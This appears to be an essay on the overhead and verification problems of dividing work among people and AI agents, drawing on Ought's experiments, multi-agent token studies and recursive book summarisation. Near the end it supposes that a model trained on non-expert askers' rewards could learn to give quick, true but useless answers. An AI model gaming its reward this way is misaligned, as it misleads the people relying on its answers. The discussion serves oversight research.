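In 2018, Ought measured the overhead of dividing questions among people. Over two months, it held seven one-hour online sessions with its web app Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

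Participants usually had 90 seconds in each workspace. Software decided who worked on what, and made sure someone had dealt with a question's subquestions before anyone returned to it. Ought had planned for a person to do this scheduling, but it proved harder than expected.

Questions that take one person 5–10 minutes took at least 1–2 hours when participants divided them, about 12 times as long. Ought doesn't specify whether this is the length of the session or everyone's time added together. If it is the length of the session, the total working time was even higher, because several people were working at once. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted within the hour, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

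These figures cover all the overhead of dividing the questions, and the share that came from explaining purposes is unknown. Participants were also learning new software and still working out how to divide questions. They had not agreed on basic habits, such as whether to use their whole time budget or return the unused part.

Sending purposes would also have used up much of the time limit, since reading four 50-word purposes takes 50 of the 90 seconds. Under the 400-character limit that Ought came to prefer, one purpose would fit beside a short question but two would not. An answerer with 15 minutes and no limit on text could read all four and lose little of that time. The burden of explaining a purpose therefore depends heavily on how small the pieces of work are.

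The sessions were too short for so much overhead, so Ought began adding participants it called oracles, who had unlimited time and full background information. They directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether the work could be divided. An oracle avoids the overhead only because it doesn't have to work in small pieces without context.

Relay, Ought's other experiment, shows that dividing work can take a lot of time even when everyone knows the purpose. Every participant could read the original puzzle, so nobody had to explain what the work was for. They still spent about 47 hours in total and solved only four puzzles, almost 12 hours per solution. Participants differed in skill, and many were new to the format. Newcomers tended to need several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in order for the next person. Ought responded by moving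 to small, regular teams.

### What AI agents spend on dividing work

In a 2025 post that Willison quotes, Anthropic estimated that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Single agents used about 4 times as many as a chat, so using several agents instead of one multiplied token use by about four. Many of the extra tokens went to additional searching, so they were not all overhead. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems make economic sense only for tasks whose value justifies the expense.

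Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more computation. They ran 260 combinations of model, team structure and test, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent needed 7.2 turns of reasoning on average. A team with an orchestrator needed 27.7 (285% more), and a team whose members could also message each other needed 44.3 (515% more).

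Overall, the orchestrated teams succeeded no more often than single agents (46.3% compared with 46.6%). Kim and colleagues also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per token. That ratio is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and nearly equal success rates, so the number of turns is a more reliable measure of the overhead.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, orchestrated teams scored 81% higher than single agents, because one subagent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, they scored 50% lower. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the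 crafting, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Dividing the task could save almost no work, so practically any message between agents added more work than it saved.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In 15 of 16 further cases, this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested, so a single agent probably now exceeds the threshold on many more tasks. Accuracy would no longer be a good reason to divide the work on those tasks, though an asker might still divide it to save time.

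Adding agents also raises total token use, even when each agent appears to become more efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose again, but the total grew throughout, so token use alone never justified adding an agent. Wu and colleagues also point out that among *n* agents there are up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. The tree of 120 delegations has 121 participants and 7,260 possible pairs, but only 120 pairs exchange messages. A tree reduces communication by preventing most of the conversations in which someone might have mentioned the purpose.

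Jain measured what it costs a strong model to supervise a weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5 either wrote code itself or delegated the writing to a small model on a laptop and inspected the result. In the comparison where delegation did worst, Claude completed all 45 tasks alone at an average cost of 15 cents. When it delegated, its own tokens cost 35 cents per task and only 12 of the 45 attempts succeeded, so each success cost $1.31, 8.6 times as much as direct coding. In an earlier study with a different small model, 26 of 30 delegated attempts succeeded, but each success still cost about 50% more than direct coding. These figures exclude the cost of running the small models.

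Jain's records don't separate the cost of specifying the work from the cost of reviewing it and recovering from failures. They do show that a badly chosen success criterion can reject working code. An automatic check rejected 36 pieces of code only because the small models had removed an underscore from the start of a parameter's name. When Jain later tested this code without that rule, 19 of the 36 worked. The rule was quick to write and to check, but it was stricter than the purpose required. Jain also cites a system that saved money by having a small model search the code and stronger models fix it. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, one more than the best strong model working alone, for about a fifth of the cost per solution.

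Repeating requests and distrusting answers can also use up the work that delegation saves. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator rejected this answer because it conflicted with its own, 2022, so the search was wasted. Repeated requests and this kind of distrust were both more common with delegation than with single agents. Forbidding models to repeat equivalent queries helped only a little.

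Garg's "The Orchestrator's Tax" describes extra work that the length of the briefs doesn't measure. In July 2026, he had four subagents working on the same software. Three took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time. But two of the subagents were changing the same part of the program, and each had to learn its design and testing conventions separately. Garg concluded that tasks requiring the same understanding should usually stay together.

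The orchestrator then suggested checking on the subagents. Garg agreed, and the tool copied a subagent's full transcript into the orchestrator's context instead of a short summary. This happened twice and added tens of thousands of tokens each time. The text stayed there for the rest of the session, so the orchestrator reprocessed it at every later step. The orchestrator judged this more wasteful than the duplicated learning, but Garg had no measurements to confirm that. Each transcript was several times as long as all 120 purposes in the tree combined.

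### A thousand agents and one theorem

Success criteria sometimes take almost no effort to send. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2026, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 proved it in 28.7 hours in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

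In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), a lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, each with a one-line description. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 results that earlier agents had proved. The helpers could ask the lead about unclear tasks and share notes in a database. Nobody told the agents how to prove the theorem or organise the work.

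If each description was 20 words long and every agent read all 60, the agents read 1.2 million words in total. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly two billion tokens the team wrote. The formal statements and definitions added to the reading, but each statement specified exactly what counted as success. A helper didn't need to know why the lead wanted a result, because Lean would accept any valid proof of it and every later step could rely on that proof.

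Writing those criteria had taken more work than sending them. The team was reproducing a proof that Anthropic had published in September, which other Claude agents had written in 11 days using about six billion tokens. For that proof, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and Anthropic reports that the agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared graph, which recorded how the statements depended on each other and helped agents decide what to prove next.

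Those earlier agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The other 800, or about 2.6%, were true but unnecessary. Some were probably part of approaches that looked promising at the time, so not all were mistakes in delegation. Lean could confirm that a theorem was correct, but agents needed the graph, which recorded each theorem's purpose, to judge whether it was worth proving.

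Most questions don't have such a check. In mathematics, a complete statement settles what counts as an answer, but no program can decide whether a hall is suitable for the donors' dinner. The organiser has to explain the dinner to someone who can judge or list everything that matters, including tables, crockery, closing dates and price. The organiser then has to check the reply personally or pay somebody else to, and that person would need a brief too.

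Tomašev and colleagues draw the same distinction. Mathematical proofs allow what they call trustless delegation, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted answerer or extensive oversight. They suggest that an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep dividing the task until it can. That may work for software with automated tests, but every division adds briefs to write and read. It may also produce subquestions like "Does the hall hold 200 people?", whose answer is easy to verify but doesn't settle whether the dinner can take place.

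### What one mind avoids

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that a tree of answerers has overhead that a single thinker does not. He accepts dividing problems, because he thinks people do it whenever they think about something hard. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend might ask what her hobbies are, think of some equipment, and realise that she would choose it better herself. They then ask what she likes but knows no more about than they do, which they could not have asked first because the question came from the failure of the previous answer.

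A lone thinker can alternate between asking and answering thousands of times, but a person with an hour in a tree can do so only a few times. Harth suggests that each answer adds to someone's understanding in proportion to what they already understand, so their understanding after *t* questions grows like (1 + *c*)*ᵗ*, where *c* is the gain from one answer. If *c* were 10%, understanding would grow 2.6-fold after 10 questions and almost 14,000-fold after 100. He presents this as a rough model, since real progress is much less regular. The person in the tree also gets better answers, because a whole branch works on each one, but Harth expects that this won't be enough for the hardest problems.

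His other argument is that a person thinking alone already knows why each question came up, while in a tree every insight has to be written out to reach an answerer and again to come back. This is a particular problem for Stuhlmüller's suggestion that askers should delegate the choice of questions. At first the asker can just send "What should I ask?", but later they have to add everything they have learned so far, which grows as the work goes on. Fifty words per purpose may therefore be a reasonable estimate for a hall but far too low for a problem that someone has been studying for weeks.

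Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people working for at most 30 minutes each and using this method to solve something like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. Before he wrote the essays, he would have said 50 to 60%. He thought that letting askers return to the same answerers and point them to other people's work would help with missing context but would not solve the other problems he raised.

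The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had some of the advantages of Harth's lone thinker, since they could work for more than a day and use each result to decide what to try next. Their success shows that a large team can avoid some of the problems he describes, but this team did so by relaxing the short time limits and separate workspaces that define Ought's version.

One reply to Harth is that answerers who share a background need much shorter briefs. Ought came to want a mostly permanent group of participants, who could become skilled at dividing questions and improve their strategies together. If a common vocabulary and common habits let people state each purpose in 10 words instead of 50, giving every answerer the immediate purpose would take 1,200 words instead of 6,000. Acquiring that background takes time, so it is worthwhile only if people work together on many questions.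 If 120 people each attended a one-hour meeting, they would spend far more time than they saved by cutting 4,800 words from the first tree.

Copies of one AI model share a background without needing meetings, so the reply is stronger for them. The Fermat agents all understood the mathematics and knew how to write Lean before the run. But like the copies of Hugh, they don't know what the asker has learned or decided since the task started, and a purpose usually depends on that. A team that has arranged dozens of dinners together will understand "the usual layout", but someone still has to tell them that this dinner will include dancing.

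## Whether checking each step reveals an answer that misses the purpose

An asker who leaves out the purpose to save effort might hope to catch useless answers by checking them afterwards. An asker who notices that an answer is useless has only wasted some time, but if nobody notices, the error goes into the final answer even though every step passed its check.

Suppose the assistant replies, "Yes, it holds 225 people standing." The organiser sees the word "standing", remembers the tables and asks again, which might take 4 minutes. If the assistant replies only "yes", the organiser books the hall, and 200 donors arrive to find 120 places. Both replies come from the same misunderstanding, but the organiser can notice it only in the longer one.

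Even if unnoticed errors are rare, a large tree is likely to contain at least one. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the tree of 120 delegations miss the purpose. If the askers recognise all six, they ask those questions again and lose about 24 minutes. If they recognise only four in five, 1% of all answers miss the purpose without anyone noticing. If the errors are independent, the chance that the tree contains at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Some of these errors would not change the final answer, but the checks would not show which ones did.

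### What a checker has to see

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on how language models reason about mathematics, expresses the hope behind local checks as a formula. Each step scores 1 if it contains no errors and 0 if it contains any, and the solution is correct only if the product is 1:

correctness of the solution = score of step 1 × score of step 2 × … × score of step *n*

If this holds, nobody has to judge the solution as a whole. But the checker in this formula scores each step with the original problem and all the earlier steps in view. In Ought's system, someone checking a step deep in the tree would see neither.

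*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an ordinary AI judge as a function that turns an item and some supplied context into a verdict. This definition shows why a checker can't judge an answer's usefulness from the subquestion and answer alone. For example, two organisers, one planning a drinks reception and the other a dinner, might both ask "Does the hall hold 200 people?" and be told "yes", which is useful only for the reception. A checker who sees only the subquestion and answer receives the same input both times, so even a more careful or intelligent checker would have no basis for giving different verdicts. The owner's hire page would let the checker confirm that the answer is true, but not that it is useful.

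The checker also needs the parent question, which is the question one level up that the subquestion is supposed to help answer. It may need the evidence behind the answer as well.

| What the checker sees | What they can judge | Likely verdict on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestion, answer and hire page | Whether the answer is true | Pass, because 225 people can stand |
| Parent question, subquestion and answer | Whether the answer seems to settle the booking | Pass, unless the checker knows about halls |
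| Parent question, subquestion, answer and hire page | Whether the answer is true and whether the organiser can rely on it | Fail, because the hall seats only 120 at round tables |

Splitting the information in the last row between two checkers would not work, because neither would compare the capacity on the hire page with the capacity the dinner requires. One would confirm that the hall holds 200 people, and the other would agree that a hall for 200 is big enough.

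Many local checks can therefore replace one global check, but only if each examines the link between an answer and the question above it. The checker reads more than a subquestion and its answer, though far less than the whole tree. The subquestions must also cover everything the parent question depends on. The organiser could get reliable answers about seating, dates and price and still have a bad evening because nobody asked about plates. To catch this, a checker has to notice that a question is missing.

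### Ought's experiment with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., Ought, 2020) describes a test of how well people could judge an argument in separate steps. An Ought employee, acting as an expert, read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. They then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

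Each judge saw a single step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and did not see the review. The judge estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that support. Ought accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The fullest versions averaged 4.2 steps, and at least four people judged each step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including those on simpler versions of the arguments. The judges disagreed widely, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

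| Rule for passing a step | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest estimate is above 23% | 10 | 1 |
| The estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50% | 12 | 9 |

Ought chose the stricter rule after seeing the data, to keep false claims out while accepting as many true ones as possible. The other rule, which it used to study the errors, gave the right verdict on 28 of the 49 claims. Rejecting every claim would have given the right verdict on 25.

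The judges did catch some bad arguments. Nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25% even at the more lenient point in the table, compared with one of the true claims. People who saw only the main claim guessed no better than chance.

In eight of the nine arguments for false claims that passed, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. In Ought's simplified version of one, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims covered what the reviewer was excited about. The second expert could not point this out because they could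 reply only with quotations from the review.

The judges who missed this gap could see the main claim and all its subclaims, so they knew what the subclaims were for. People need to see the parent question to judge whether an answer is useful, but seeing it doesn't ensure that they notice what is missing.

Other errors came from missing facts. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the judges saw only 200 characters of rebuttal. Even if they had known the subclaim's purpose, they would not have known the activists' ages.

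Ought warned against applying the results broadly, partly because the same employees wrote the claims and the arguments and knew the aim of the experiment. Ought also had nobody judge the complete arguments without the review, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from dividing the arguments into steps.

AI checkers have made similar mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models that check mathematical proofs step by step, found that they often accepted incomplete arguments. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. A fairly strong open model accepted the step, while human annotators noticed the gap. These models are now well out of date. A computer-checked proof also can't contain such a gap.

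### Summarising novels in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary was left. People wrote and compared summaries of individual pieces to train it. Reading and summarising a whole book took them over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a single piece.

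The model always had the same general purpose, to summarise part of a story, but a passage often didn't show what the summary of the whole book would need. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may seem trivial until the ending. The book summary could also miss a growing resentment between two characters if each sign of it was too minor for a chapter summary.

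For context, the researchers gave the model as many of its own summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit, which helped in early tests. Adding the original text of those parts worked less well because the model didn't have room for enough of it. The model can learn from earlier summaries who a character is, but not which clue will matter 200 pages later.

The people who checked the summaries were similarly limited, because they compared each one only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. If one of those reported a marriage proposal, a higher-level summary that repeated it counted as accurate, even if the book contained no proposal. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book, but decided against it because of the models' short contexts and the extra complexity.

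Wu and colleagues did check whole-book summaries, by having two people read each of 40 recent books and rate summaries of it. The whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Missing context was one cause of the low scores, but the model also frequently confused characters. Good ratings for the pieces did not guarantee a good summary of the book, and people found out how large the difference was only by reading whole books.

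Wu and colleagues also ran a small test of what happens when every step receives the final purpose, which here was to answer a question about a book's plot. In one version, the model summarised the book as usual and they looked for the answer in the final summary. In the other, they added the question to every step and told the model to answer it or, if it couldn't, to summarise the relevant information. They judged 29 of 100 questions correctly answerable with the question added, compared with 10 without it.

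The researchers graded the results themselves, and some questions were about a different book from the one supplied. But chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, which suggests that the ordinary summaries had left out a lot of relevant material. Someone checking an ordinary summary of a single passage could not have objected to those omissions without knowing the question. The drawback was that the model had to process the entire book again for each question.

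### Testing judges with and without the parent question

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown judges the same answers to subquestions with and without the parent question. The closest, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested reward models, which score other models' answers, by removing the mathematics problem and leaving only the worked solution. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average with the problem included and 66.1% with it removed, compared with 64.4% for a model answering without this selection.

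Removing the parent question could matter much more for the hall, because a worked solution usually reveals most of the problem it solves, while "yes" reveals nothing about a dinner. The reward models were also small and are now old. Their scores changed more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in a problem or paired a solution with the wrong problem than when they removed the question. But the study suggests that a judge may make little use of the question even when it is available.

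A judge's instructions also affect what it looks for. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), the judge of a subtask is told to check whether the answer is correct and whether any further delegation was useful, but not whether the answer helps with the larger task. It could therefore mark "yes" about the hall as a success. The instructions for judging the whole task do include a penalty for subtasks that weren't useful for it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), checkers report "task mismatch" as a separate kind of error when a solution answers something other than the question. That instruction would help with the hall only if "the question" meant the one about the dinner.

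A direct test could pair each subquestion and answer with two parent questions, so that the same answer is useful for one and useless for the other. "Yes, it holds 200" would appear once with the drinks reception and once with the dinner. Judges who couldn't see the parent question couldn't tell the two cases apart, so they would be right half the time on average. Accuracy above that level among judges who could see it would measure how well they used the purpose. Researchers should count both the useless answers that judges accept and the useful ones they reject, since a judge who distrusts everything would cause many questions to be repeated unnecessarily. They should also compare judges who know the subject with judges who don't.

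### The asker as checker

There is some evidence that checks against the overall goal are worthwhile, although a separate checker may seem unnecessary because the asker already knows the purpose and has to read the answer anyway. Cemri and colleagues treat verification failures as one of three broad groups of failures in multi-agent systems. Buteau's *multi agent systems fail like organizations* describes one of their examples, a chess program that passed superficial checks but was unusable because it didn't follow the real rules of the game. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) reports that adding a check against the high-level objective improved results by 15.6%.

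An asker can know the purpose and still accept a useless answer. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, the orchestrators had the user's original request, but GPT-5 did not notice that 2015 was the release year of a song and not of the novel. On recent facts, about a third of final answers were wrong under delegation, yet orchestrators questioned or rejected only 3.2% of the subagents' replies. They sent the same task out again after 8.6% of replies, but this did not suggest that they had spotted errors, because the rate after correct replies was 8.8%.

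People also fail to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question, especially if that question resembles the right one. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton showed people a mock political debate in which a speaker was asked about illegal drugs but talked about universal health care. Only 39% could later pick the question out of four options, compared with 88% when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. In another experiment, 54% remembered the question when it was about drugs, and 70% when it was about the War on Terror, which was less similar to the answer. These people were only watching the debate, so someone who had asked the question and needed the answer might well pay closer attention.

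Their results suggest keeping the question in view while reading the answer. Someone who delegates a subquestion should also keep its purpose in view. An organiser who rereads "Does the hall hold 200 people?" next to "yes" will find that they match, but is more likely to wonder what "hold" meant after rereading "200 people have to sit and eat in one room".

This still relies on the organiser knowing enough to question the answer. Someone who has never hired a hall may see nothing wrong with it, even if they keep the dinner in mind. A caterer would probably notice the problem at once, but would also need a brief. Tomašev and colleagues point out that relying on human experts can create a bottleneck, because checking long chains of reasoning is demanding and people miss errors.

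Factored cognition is meant to help askers who lack expertise. If such an asker also supplies the reward in training, a model could learn that a quick, true "yes" gets as much reward as a seated-capacity figure that takes longer to find.

The answerer can make the asker's job easier by including the conditions under which an answer is true. If an organiser asks how many people a hall holds and is told "It holds 225 standing, according to the owner's website", the organiser can see that the figure isn't for seated guests without knowing anything about halls. Answerers could follow a rule to always include conditions and sources without knowing the purpose of the question. The rule would help askers notice some errors and ask again, but it would not reveal other problems, such as the kitchen having only 120 plates.
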